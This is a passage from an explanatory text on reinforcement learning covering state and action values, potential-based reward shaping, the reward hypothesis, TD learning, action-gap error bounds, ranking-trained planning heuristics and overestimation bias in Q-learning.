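Suppose each action has only one possible next state, s′, and all the actions in a state earn the same reward r. Then Q(s,a) = r + γV(s′). Since r and γ are the same for every action, the best action is the one that leads to the highest-ranked next state. Any other set of numbers that ranked the states in the same order would lead to the same choice.

In golf, the order of states would be enough to decide the best action if the player could place every shot exactly. Every stroke adds 1 to the score, so the player would only have to know which of the positions within reach is best. The order is also enough in checkers, if we treat the result of the game as the value of the final position. A program that looks several moves ahead takes the highest score at its own turns and the lowest at its opponent's. Both operations select one of the scores, so the program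 would choose the same moves with any other scores that kept the positions in the same order. In backgammon, the program would also have to average over the dice, and the order would no longer be enough to decide the best move.

The junction example involves no chance, but its rewards differ. Under the policy "near, stop", B has a value of 1 and A has a value of 0. But near is the better action at S, with a value of 2 against 0.9 for the other action, because of the reward on the way to A.

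The size of the values matters here even though nothing is random. Suppose a faulty critic multiplies every state value by 3. The states stay in the same order, but going far now appears to be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the agent wrongly prefers it to going near, which is worth 2. Multiplying the rewards by 3 as well would restore the correct choice.

The order of the action values within a state always identifies the best action, because each one already includes the reward and the average over possible next states. Sutton and Barto describe the action-value function as storing the results of all one-step searches. An agent with this function can choose well without knowing anything about how the environment works, whereas an agent with only state values must also know the rewards and the probabilities of the next states.

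### Chance makes the size of the values matter

Suppose one action always leads to a state worth 5, and another leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 9. Neither earns a reward on the way, and we can ignore the discount because it affects both equally. The second action is worth 4.5 on average, so the first is better. If we square the values, the three states are worth 0, 25 and 81 and rank exactly as before. But the second action is now worth 40.5 on average and the first is worth 25, so the second is better.

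The gamble and the sure thing have equal expected value when the probability of the best state is 5/9 (about 0.56) with the original values, or 25/81 (about 0.31) with the squared values. At any probability between these two, the best action is the sure thing with the original values but the gamble with the squared values.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person can compare any two gambles and has preferences that meet a few consistency conditions, every outcome can be given a number, called a utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. These numbers are fixed except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling all the values in the example and adding 1 gives 11 for the sure thing and 10 for the gamble, which leaves the choice unchanged. Squaring the values changes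 more than the zero point and unit, so it can reverse a choice.

Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a value such as 4.3 has meaning only as part of a set of numbers that represents a preference. So an agent in an environment with chance needs to know the order of states and how large the gaps between their values are, relative to one another and to the rewards along the way, but it does not need absolute values.

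### The order depends on the policy and the discount factor

The value of a state depends on the policy, so the order of states can change when the policy does. Under "near, stop", S ranks above B by 2 to 1, but once the agent learns to go on at B, B ranks above S by 9 to 2.

Two policies can't always be ranked. Sutton and Barto count one policy as at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high in every state. Suppose one agent always goes near at S and goes on at B half the time, while another always goes far at S and goes on at B one time in four. The first policy has values of 2 at S and 5 at B, and the second has 2.7 at S and 3 at B. The second is better at S and the first is better at B, so neither ranks above the other. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state, so it is at least as good as every other policy.

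The discount factor can also change the order. For an agent that makes the best choices, going far at S is worth 10γ² and going near is worth 2. Going far is better only if γ exceeds √0.2, or about 0.447.

| Discount factor | V(S) | V(B) | Best action at S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 | 1.5 | near |
| 0.4 | 2 | 4 | near |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | far |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 | far |

B is worth more than S once γ passes 0.2, but the best action at S doesn't change until γ passes 0.447. Between these two values, the agent should still go near, even though B is also worth more than A.

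An exercise in the textbook has the same feature in a task that never ends. In one state, the agent can go left, for a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back, or right, for 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. With a discount factor of γ, always going left gives a return of 1/(1 − γ²), and always going right gives 2γ/(1 − γ²). Left is better at γ = 0, the two tie at γ = 0.5, and right is better at γ = 0.9, by 9.47 to 5.26. Over any long period, going right collects twice as much reward, so choosing γ = 0.4 for convenience would train the agent to go left and collect half of what it could.

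### Potential-based shaping

The examples so far changed the order of states and sometimes the best action with it. It is also possible to put the states in almost any order without affecting a single decision. The method is to add an extra reward for each move, computed from a function Φ that assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

instead of r. The function Φ is called a potential, by analogy with physics, where the energy gained between two points depends only on the points and not on the route. For a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the new return is

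G′ = [r₁ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₂ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[r₃ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, so G′ = G − Φ(s₀). Averaging over runs gives

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the advantages don't change either.

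We can use this to reverse the order of the states in the junction example. Under the best policy, the values are 10 at C, 9 at B and 8.1 at S. If Φ is 9 at C, 5 at B and 0 at S, the new values are 1 at C, 4 at B and 8.1 at S. The fourth column of the table gives the rewards that produce these values.

| State | Action | Original reward | Reward that reverses the order | Reward when Φ is the optimal value |
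|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | near | 2 | 2 | −6.1 |
| S | far | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| B | stop | 1 | −4 | −8 |
| B | go | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| C | (only one) | 10 | 1 | 0 |

With the reversed order, going on at B leads from a state worth 4 to a state worth 1, but it is still the right choice. Going on earns a reward of 3.1, for a total of 3.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 4, while stopping gives −4. The gap is 8, as before. The potential adds to the reward for reaching the next state whatever it subtracts from that state's value.

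In the last column, the potential equals the optimal value of each state, and every state then has a value of 0 under the best policy. Because the states all tie, their order no longer helps an agent choose an action. Each reward now equals the advantage of its action, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would choose correctly everywhere, contrary to the rule of seeking the highest value rather than the highest reward. (If the next state is random, this is true of the average reward for each action.) Anyone who knew this potential would already have solved the problem, so in practice designers use a rough guess at the values, mainly to guide learning when rewards are rare.

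Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other such change to the rewards may make a worse policy optimal, except for multiplying them all by a positive number. For example, a bonus of 7 for going near would raise its value to 9, above the 8.1 for far. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* notes that early attempts at shaping did change the best policy in unpredictable ways.

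In a task with episodes, the guarantee can fail unless the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, because the agent makes no further move on which shaping could subtract the potential. If Φ were 8 at A and 0 everywhere else, going near would earn 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2, and the agent would choose it.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the theorem by describing every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies. Beyond those the theorem covers, one such change is to redistribute the reward for an action among the states the action might lead to, keeping the average the same.

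Shaping also preserves the ranking of all policies from the starting state, because it lowers that state's value by the same amount, Φ(s₀), under every policy. Two designers could therefore give their agents the same task, in the sense that every policy would rank the same for both, even though one agent has its highest value at C and the other at S. We can't conclude from the values alone that the first agent is trying to reach C and the second is trying to avoid it.

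### What an expectation leaves out

A state's value is its average return, so a state with a certain return of 5 has the same value as one where the return is 0 or 10 with equal probability. An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between them, even if the person relying on it would much prefer to avoid a return of 0.

An agent can instead learn the whole distribution of returns. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) did this in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, using a version of the Bellman equation for distributions. To find the possible returns from a state, the agent takes the possible returns from each next state, multiplies them by γ, adds the reward, and mixes the results according to their probabilities.

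From S, the coin-tossing agent gets a return of 2 with probability ½, 0.9 with probability ¼, or 8.1 with probability ¼. Its average return is 3.25, which it never gets on any one run.

Bellemare and his coauthors tested their algorithm on Atari video games and reported the best results at the time. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the algorithm learns a probability for each of a set of possible returns. There is also some evidence from biology. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) describes recordings of single cells that a distributional model predicted more accurately than models based on the average, and *Learning to Play* mentions related work on dopamine in mice.

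Even if an agent learns the distribution of returns, its choices don't account for risk if it still picks the action with the highest average return. To account for risk, it needs a different objective, such as the average return minus a penalty for variance.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines whether the designer could avoid this by building the caution into the reward. Its example compares a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would prefer the sure 5. Economists represent such a preference with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the payoff grows. If utility is the square root of the payoff, for instance, the sure 5 has a utility of 2.24, while the gamble averages a utility of 1.66.

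In reinforcement learning, the corresponding step would be to find a new reward whose return is always the square root of the old return. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible in general, whether the curve is a square root, a logarithm or any other. If two reward functions put all conceivable runs in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

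A reward depends only on the current state and action, but a cautious agent has to consider what it has already collected. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the second plan is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward.

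The problem disappears when the state contains that memory. In the junction example, only one route leads to each state, so the state determines what the agent has collected. A designer could replace the rewards of 2, 1 and 10 with 1.41, 1.05 and 3.51, which would change the return of every run to its square root. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this exception for such branching problems. They object that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the new rewards would not produce the same behaviour in a different one.

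### The reward hypothesis

Caution is one of several things that a designer might want but be unable to express as a reward. The number of such things bears on the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Richard Sutton put the hypothesis in writing in 2004, and he and Barto credit it to a suggestion by Michael Littman.

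Whether this is true depends on what counts as expressing a goal. If the goal is only for the agent to follow one particular policy with no randomness, a suitable reward always exists, because the designer can give 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for every other action. The claim becomes more interesting when the goal also covers which other policies are acceptable, or how the imperfect ones compare.

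Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the runs an agent might produce. They proved that each kind includes goals that no reward based only on the current step can express.

One of their examples has two states with the same two actions in each. The designer wants the agent to take a different action in each state, but doesn't mind which action it takes in which state. Suppose a reward made both of these policies optimal. Then the two actions would tie for the highest action value in each state. An agent can choose any of the tied actions without losing value, so the reward would also make it optimal to take the same action in both states, which the designer doesn't want. The same problem arises with a more practical goal, which is for an agent on a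 grid to keep moving in any one direction.

Such cases are not rare, at least in small problems. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting some of the sets failed, and more failed when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They caution that these trends may not hold in other environments. They also found an efficient way to decide whether a goal has a suitable reward and construct one if it does. The method compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it by a single action, so the designer has to know the environment. A goal may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

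### Conditions for a reward to exist

Bowling and colleagues approached the hypothesis from the other side and asked what a goal must be like for a reward to express it. They began with preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Their theorem gives five conditions, which are together necessary and sufficient. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern:

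- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: a preference for X over Y survives if the same chance of a third outcome Z is mixed into both.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

These are enough to give every history a utility. One could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but computing that reward might require a complete memory of the past. The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. If the same step comes before two possible futures, it must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed number from 0 to 1, whatever the futures are. Under the five conditions, the utility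 u of a history that begins with a step t and continues with h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

This is the recursion behind the Bellman equation, but here it is derived from preferences instead of assumed. The discount factor may vary from step to step, which gives the designer more freedom than a single γ would.

The two-state example breaks the fifth condition. The designer wants the agent to take a different action in the next state from the one it took in the first, so the preference between actions in the next state reverses when the first action changes. No number between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. Abel and colleagues later showed that adding suitable information to the state solves the problem. If the agent remembers its last action, it can be rewarded for taking a different one. Adding information also works for the agent that balances a random first reward. In both cases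 the problem is how the designer described the state, and a single number is still enough.

### Goals that break the other conditions

Objections to completeness are harder to answer by changing the state. Someone may be unable to rank an outcome with more justice against one with more mercy, which is different from finding them equally good. A reward puts every outcome on the same scale, so it can't represent this difference. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must therefore limit agents to goals without incomparable values. This restricts what a reward can mean, though an agent that has to act will still choose one outcome or the other.

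A single reward can combine several objectives as a weighted sum. An autonomous taxi, for example, can earn weighted points for safety, punctuality and saving energy. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues similarly that a fixed rule can combine an animal's separate drives into one number, and that if the importance of the drives varies with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. But Skalse and Abate prove that a weighted sum is the only way to combine objectives into a single reward. If a designer wants to rank policies by their worst score on any objective, or to put safety strictly first and use speed only to break ties, no single reward gives the same ranking except in trivial cases.

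This result depends on a strict requirement that the reward rank every pair of policies correctly. In a finite problem, a large enough weight on safety would still select the right best policy among the deterministic ones. Skalse and Abate reply that training seldom finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre policies that training might produce. Their reply is reasonable for a robot that will never be perfect, but in a small problem that an algorithm can solve exactly, it may be enough for the reward to identify the best policy.

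A limit on an average conflicts with independence. Suppose a delivery company wants the most profit it can get with an average safety score of at least 0. Plan X has a profit of 1 and a safety score of 0. Plan Y has a profit of 3 and a safety score of −1, so the company rejects it and chooses X. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the company carries out its chosen plan or plan Z, which has a profit of 0 and a safety score of 1. X then averages 0.5 in profit and 0.5 in safety, while Y averages 1.5 in profit and 0 in safety. Both are now acceptable and Y has the higher profit, so adding the same chance of Z to both plans has reversed the company's preference.

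Bowling and colleagues use an example of this type to show that their definition of a goal excludes such goals. This could be a fault in the goal, since the company lets safe days offset dangerous ones, or in the definition, since people do set limits on averages. Both views are consistent with the theorem. Researchers who want such a limit can give the agent several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be described with multiple rewards, though not always with a single one.

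Skalse and Abate describe another kind of goal, which concerns what an agent could do rather than what it does. For example, a designer might instruct a robot to always remain able to return to its starting point. The robot need never go back, so no event in its history shows whether it has obeyed. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise each one. In an unfamiliar environment, the designer has no such list, and Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses a goal of this kind in every environment, unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible.

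Algorithms exist for many of these goals, including strict priorities, limits on averages and aversion to risk, so a designer who knows that a goal is of this kind can use one of them. It is harder when a program infers the reward from people's behaviour or from their choices between examples. Most such programs look for a single reward that depends only on the current step, and they return the best fit even if no reward of that form can express the people's preferences.

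## How are state values learned, and how accurate must they be?

Policy evaluation and value iteration both need the probabilities of the possible next states and rewards. An agent that doesn't know these probabilities has to estimate values from its own experience, and its estimates will contain errors. An error does harm only if it changes what the agent does, so a small error can do much more harm than a large one.

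### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning

In Monte Carlo learning, the agent plays an episode to the end, works out the return that followed each state, and moves its estimate for that state part of the way towards the return:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose the coin-tossing agent in the junction example estimates V(S) = 3, V(B) = 4 and V(C) = 10, and α = 0.1. On its next run it goes far, continues to C and collects the 10. The return from S is 8.1, so the new estimate of V(S) is 3 + 0.1 × (8.1 − 3) = 3.51. If the coin at B had landed the other way, the return would have been 0.9 and the estimate would have dropped to 2.79. Returns from S average the true value of 3.25 over many runs, but any single return depends on every later coin toss, and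 in a long game it depends on hundreds of moves.

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, doesn't wait for the end. After one step it uses the reward and the current estimate for the next state in place of the full return:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

On the same run, the agent can update V(S) as soon as it reaches B. The reward was 0 and B's estimate is 4, so the target is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and V(S) moves to 3 + 0.1 × (3.6 − 3) = 3.06. This update is much less noisy because the later coin toss at B doesn't affect it. But the target includes the error in B's estimate. B is really worth 5, so the target after going far should be 4.5. If V(B) stayed at 4, V(S) would settle around ½ × 2 + ½ × 3.6 = 2.8 instead of 3.25. V(S) can't become accurate until updates at B correct V(B), and this step-by-step correction is slow when rewards are rare.

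TD learning also makes better use of data when several routes pass through the same state. For example, an agent might have gone far from S only once, stopping at B for a return of 0.9, and started seven other runs at B. Over all eight visits to B, it stopped four times and went on four times. A Monte Carlo estimate for going far uses only the single run from S, which gives 0.9. A TD estimate uses B's average over all eight visits, which is 5, and gives the correct value of 4.5. N-step learning is a compromise in which the agent collects several real rewards before using an estimate.

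The bracketed term in the TD update is called the TD error. When the values are correct, the average TD error after an action equals that action's advantage.

Q-learning applies the TD idea to action values:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum lets the agent learn the values of the best policy while it follows another one. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) analyses a method that trains a network on state values without the maximum and picks actions with a predictive model. The method therefore learns the values of what the agent actually does, including exploration. If a junction agent makes the best choice at B 90% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, the method would give B a value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6 instead of 9, and more data would not close the gap.

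### TD-Gammon and AlphaZero

Q-learning converges to the optimal action values if it stores the values in a table, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step size is reduced at a suitable rate. Backgammon and chess have far too many positions for a table, so programs for these games estimate the values with a neural network.

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained such a network for backgammon by TD learning. His program, TD-Gammon, played against itself, and after each roll of the dice it chose the move that led to the position with the highest estimate. It played nearly as well as the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, used Monte Carlo targets. The network that guided its search predicted the result of the game from each position, and training moved that prediction towards the result of the self-play game.

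Neither network could have been accurate on every position. But a player compares only the positions it can reach, and those usually have much in common. If the estimates for all of them are too high by the same amount, the error doesn't change which move ranks best.

### The worst case

There is a classical bound on how much a greedy agent can lose when its estimates are wrong. Suppose that every estimated state value is within ε of the optimal one, and that the agent knows the rewards and the transition probabilities. When it compares two actions, it may overestimate what follows the worse one by ε and underestimate what follows the better one by ε. After discounting, it can therefore choose an action worth up to 2γε less than the best. By the performance difference lemma, the total loss is the discounted sum of these shortfalls over all the steps the agent takes, which is at most

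2γε + γ(2γε) + γ²(2γε) + … = 2γε/(1 − γ).

Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, credits this bound to Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 19.8. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so an error of 0.1, a thousandth of that range, could lower the agent's return by about a fifth of the range.

A small example shows that such a loss can happen. In state X, the agent can stay, with a reward of −0.198, or move to state Y, with a reward of 0, and get 0 forever after. Both states have an optimal value of 0. If the estimates are 0.1 for X and −0.1 for Y, staying appears to be worth −0.198 + 0.99 × 0.1 = −0.099, and leaving 0.99 × (−0.1) = −0.099. The two tie, so the agent may stay. It faces the same tie at every later step, so it may stay forever, losing 0.198 per step, for a total discounted loss of 0.198/(1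 − 0.99) = 19.8.

In the junction example, by contrast, the bound is far too pessimistic. Suppose every estimate is wrong by up to 6 in either direction. B's optimal value is 9, so its estimate is at least 3, and going far at S appears to be worth at least 2.7, more than the 2 for going near. C's estimate is at least 4, so going on at B appears to be worth at least 3.6, more than the 1 for stopping. The agent makes both choices correctly and loses nothing, but the bound allows a loss of 108 when the best possible return is 8.1.

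### The action gap

The junction agent can tolerate such errors because its best actions are much better than the alternatives. The action gap in a state is the difference in action value between the best action and the second best. Under the optimal policy, the gap is 6.1 at S and 8 at B. If each estimated action value is wrong by less than half the gap, the best action still has the highest estimate, and greater accuracy would not change the choice.

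Farahmand's argument combines this with a second observation, that where the gap is small, the wrong action costs little. For two actions and estimates within ε of the true action values, the agent can choose wrongly only where the gap is at most 2ε, and each wrong choice then costs at most 2ε. It remains to count the states with small gaps. Suppose that the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, weighting each state by how often the optimal policy visits it in the long run. A larger exponent ζ means that near-ties are rarer. The expected loss is then at most

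C × 2ε × c(2ε)^ζ,

where C allows for the discounted sum over time and for the fact that the agent may visit other states than the optimal policy does. With ζ = 0, which assumes nothing about the gaps, halving ε halves the bound, as in the classical result. With ζ = 1, halving ε divides it by four.

Farahmand tested this on a chain of 500 states with random movement and γ = 0.95, solved by value iteration. After k sweeps, the error in the values had shrunk in proportion to γᵏ, and the loss roughly in proportion to γ^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 sweeps reduce the error by a factor of 13 and the loss by a factor of about 115.

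The theorem's guarantee depends heavily on the constant C. In the two-state loop, the optimal policy leaves X at once and never returns, so X has no weight in the count of small gaps. The mistaken agent spends all its time in X, which makes C infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee. When the gap is small, making a mistake once loses little reward, but the losses add up if the agent keeps returning to the same state and repeating it.

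Kolomeytsev derived a similar result for agents that learn only state values and score actions with a model. The errors that enter training through wrongly chosen actions are of order Λ^(1+ζ/p), where Λ combines the error in the scores with the amount by which the network has changed since its last frozen copy. The value of p is 1 if the errors are measured by a plain average over states and 2 if they are measured by a root mean square, which gives more weight to rare large errors. With ζ = 1, halving Λ divides the errors by 4 for the plain average and by about 2.8 for the root mean square. Kolomeytsev also constructed a one-step problem that attains this exponent, so no proof can improve it without further assumptions. In another of his constructions, the loss never falls to zero, however long training continues, because the scores stay wrong.

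### Making the gap wider

When an agent makes decisions in quick succession, each action has little effect on the outcome because the next can undo it. The differences in value between actions are then tiny, so a small error in the value estimates can make the agent choose the wrong action at every step.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) changes the update rule to counter this. Under its consistent Bellman operator, an action that leads back to the same state is valued as if the agent would take it again. In the two-state loop, the ordinary value of staying is −0.198, because the agent is assumed to leave on the next step. Under the consistent rule, the value becomes −19.8, the solution to Q = −0.198 + 0.99Q. Leaving is still worth 0 and is still the best action, but the gap is a hundred times wider, so errors of 0.1 can no longer reverse the order of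 the two actions.

Few problems return to exactly the same state, so Bellemare and colleagues also used a more general rule, based on Leemon Baird's advantage learning. Each update lowers an action's value by α times the gap between it and the value of the best action in that state. If the values settle, every gap has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − α), which is ten for α = 0.9. They proved that a family of such rules still leads to an optimal policy when the values are stored exactly, even though the values of the inferior actions may never converge.

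In one test, an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal one kilometre away. It made a hundred decisions a second, and a successful run typically took 50,000 or more. The agent's values were stored on a coarse grid, where a single cell covered 36 degrees of the bicycle's angle to the goal, while one time step usually changed that angle by less than a fifth of a degree. With the ordinary rule, the early policies circled the goal forever. The consistent rule took fewer iterations to produce policies that reached the goal.

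They also changed the update rule in DQN, a DeepMind program that learns Atari games by Q-learning with a neural network, and kept the rest of the program the same. Over 60 games, with ten runs on each, advantage learning scored significantly higher than the original on 37 games and lower on one. The median improvement was 8.4% and the mean was 27.0%, so a minority of games accounted for much of the gain.

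Advantage learning widens the gap between the actions' values, which helps against errors that don't grow with the gap, such as those from fitting a network or interpolating between grid points. It doesn't help if errors in the update's rewards or next-state values make the inferior action look better, because it then widens the gap in favour of that action.

Another approach is to leave the values unchanged and train a separate policy to copy the best action in each state. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) do this with a classifier in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, weighting each wrong choice by the action gap. The weights matter when the classifier can't get every state right. Suppose it has to choose the same action in two states with different best actions, and the gap is 8 in the first state and 0.1 in the second. An unweighted loss counts the two possible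 mistakes equally, whereas the weighted loss leads the classifier to choose the best action for the first state. Farahmand and colleagues add that a good policy is sometimes simpler to represent than a good value function, and that a classifier can smooth out noise in the estimated best actions.

### Training on order instead of magnitude

If rough values often lead to the right choice, it may be better to train a model to rank states correctly and ignore the size of the values. Researchers have tested this directly in automated planning, where a program is given the exact effects of each action and must find a sequence that reaches a goal. The program decides where to search next using a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost from each state. This estimate is a state value with the sign reversed.

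In greedy best-first search, the planner keeps a list of the states it has found but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest heuristic value. As in checkers, only the order of the values affects the search. But training a model to predict the remaining cost penalises every error in the size of the values, even those that leave the order unchanged.

Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2016), in *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics*, compared the two kinds of training on four problem types from a 2014 planning competition. For each type they took at most ten solved problems and used the states along one good plan for each. They trained one linear model to predict the number of steps left (ridge regression) and another to put pairs of states from the same plan in the right order (a ranking support vector machine, or RankSVM). Both models used the same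 features, drawn from the rough plans that two standard heuristics, FF and CEA, produce for a simplified problem. Each planner then had 30 minutes per test problem. These are the results with features that describe pairs of actions:

| Problem type | Features from | Solved, regression | Solved, ranking | Error in steps, regression | Error in steps, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | FF | 15 | 34 | 3.8 | 418.8 |
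| Transport | FF | 4 | 20 | 27.6 | 162.1 |
| Transport | CEA | 2 | 31 | 30.7 | 159.1 |
| Parking | FF | 2 | 8 | 4.3 | 18.3 |
| Parking | CEA | 1 | 10 | 4.4 | 45.8 |
| No-mystery | FF | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 39.4 |
| No-mystery | CEA | 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 6.4 |

On elevators, the ranking model had an error over a hundred times larger than the regression model's, but solved more than twice as many of the 35 problems. It misordered about one pair of states in 5,000, against one in 700 for regression. Learning wasn't essential here, as the original CEA heuristic solved all 35. On no-mystery, ranking brought no gain, although it ordered the states it was scored on nearly perfectly. These problems have many dead ends, from which no plan can reach the goal. Garrett and colleagues suggest that failing to recognise a dead end does more harm than misordering nearby states. The training states all came from successful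 plans, so they included no dead ends.

Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, extended the comparison to neural networks and to A*, a search method that explores the state with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the heuristic's value. Because A* uses this sum, ordering states correctly by the heuristic alone isn't enough. Ordering them correctly by the sum is enough, so a ranking loss for A* compares the sums.

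Even an exact heuristic doesn't make A* fully efficient. Every state on every optimal path then has the same sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost, so if there are many equally good paths, the search can spread over all of them. Chrestien and colleagues wanted a search that explores only the states on one optimal path. A search does this exactly when, at each step, the next state on that path has a strictly lower score than every other state waiting to be explored. Their ranking loss penalises violations of this condition. It never compares two states on the path with each other, because they are never waiting at the same time.

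They trained heuristics for eight types of problem and tested some of them on harder problems than those in training. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, they trained on mazes with three boxes and tested on mazes with up to seven. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with A* for some of the harder tests.

| Problem | Regression | Ranking, path only | Ranking, path and neighbours |
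|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 36 | 75 | 91 |
| Sokoban, 7 boxes | 42 | 47 | 55 |
| Maze with teleports, 60 × 60 | 32 | 35 | 49 |
| Sliding puzzle, 7 × 7 | 32 | 36 | 39 |

Chrestien and colleagues conclude that ranking is always better than regression. With A*, the ranking loss designed for it gave better results than regression in all 16 comparisons. With greedy search, the matching ranking loss gave better results in 12 and tied in the other four, three of which were problems that both methods solved completely. The loss also has to suit the search algorithm. On the 60 × 60 mazes, A* solved only 37% with a heuristic trained for greedy search, compared with 49% with the one trained for A*.

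Part of the gain came from the training data rather than from ranking itself. The regression loss used only states on the solution path, so it didn't penalise a low score for a state just off the path, and such a score could mislead the search. The full ranking loss also used states one step off the path. A simpler ranking loss (the middle column of the table) used only the path, as regression did. It accounts for most of the improvement on elevators but only 3 of the 17 points on the mazes. Regression could use neighbouring states too, but someone would first have to solve the problem from each of them to find its true cost. For the ranking loss, it is enough to know that they are not on the path.

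These results apply to planning without chance, where a search uses values only to order states. An agent that averages over uncertain outcomes needs the size of the values, for the reasons in the previous section. TD learning also requires it, because its target adds a reward to a discounted value. A score trained only on order can't serve as V(s′) in that target, and an agent can't use it to calculate advantages.

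### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The errors described so far could be overestimates or underestimates. An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value is more likely to choose an overestimated action than an underestimated one, because overestimation raises an action's rank.

If ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has its own normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. The highest estimate averages 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred. This overestimate is systematic because the agent uses the same noisy estimates both to choose an action and to judge how good it is.

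In Q-learning this bias spreads, because the highest estimate in the next state becomes part of the target for the current one. If every state had ten such actions and the noise never averaged out, the values would end up too high by 0.9 × 1.54/(1 − 0.9), or about 13.9, at γ = 0.9, and by about 152 at γ = 0.99. The noise in a table of values shrinks as data accumulates, but some of it can persist in a network that keeps changing.

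The bias does harm when it is larger for some actions than for others. Suppose one action ends the episode with a reward of 0.5, and another leads to a state with ten worthless actions and noisy estimates. With γ = 0.9, the second action appears to be worth 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 on average, so the agent tends to prefer it. Bellemare and colleagues point out that the bias is strongest when action values are close together. In their tests, the rules that widened the gap between action values also gave lower and more realistic values in the game Space Invaders, and the researchers suspect this was because the bias was smaller.

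In double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, the agent learns two sets of estimates from different data. It picks the action with the highest estimate in one set and takes that action's value from the other. Errors in the second set do not affect the choice, so in the example with ten worthless actions, the resulting estimate averages 0.

Double Q-learning can underestimate the maximum when the actions differ in value. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, with the same noise as before. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20. Double Q-learning selects the better action from the first set of estimates 76% of the time, so its result averages 0.76, below the true maximum of 1. Underestimating is often safer, since the agent isn't drawn towards actions it undervalues, and some later methods deliberately use the lower of two networks' estimates. But if the agent underestimates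 a good action, it may never try it and so never correct the estimate.

### Learning from fixed data

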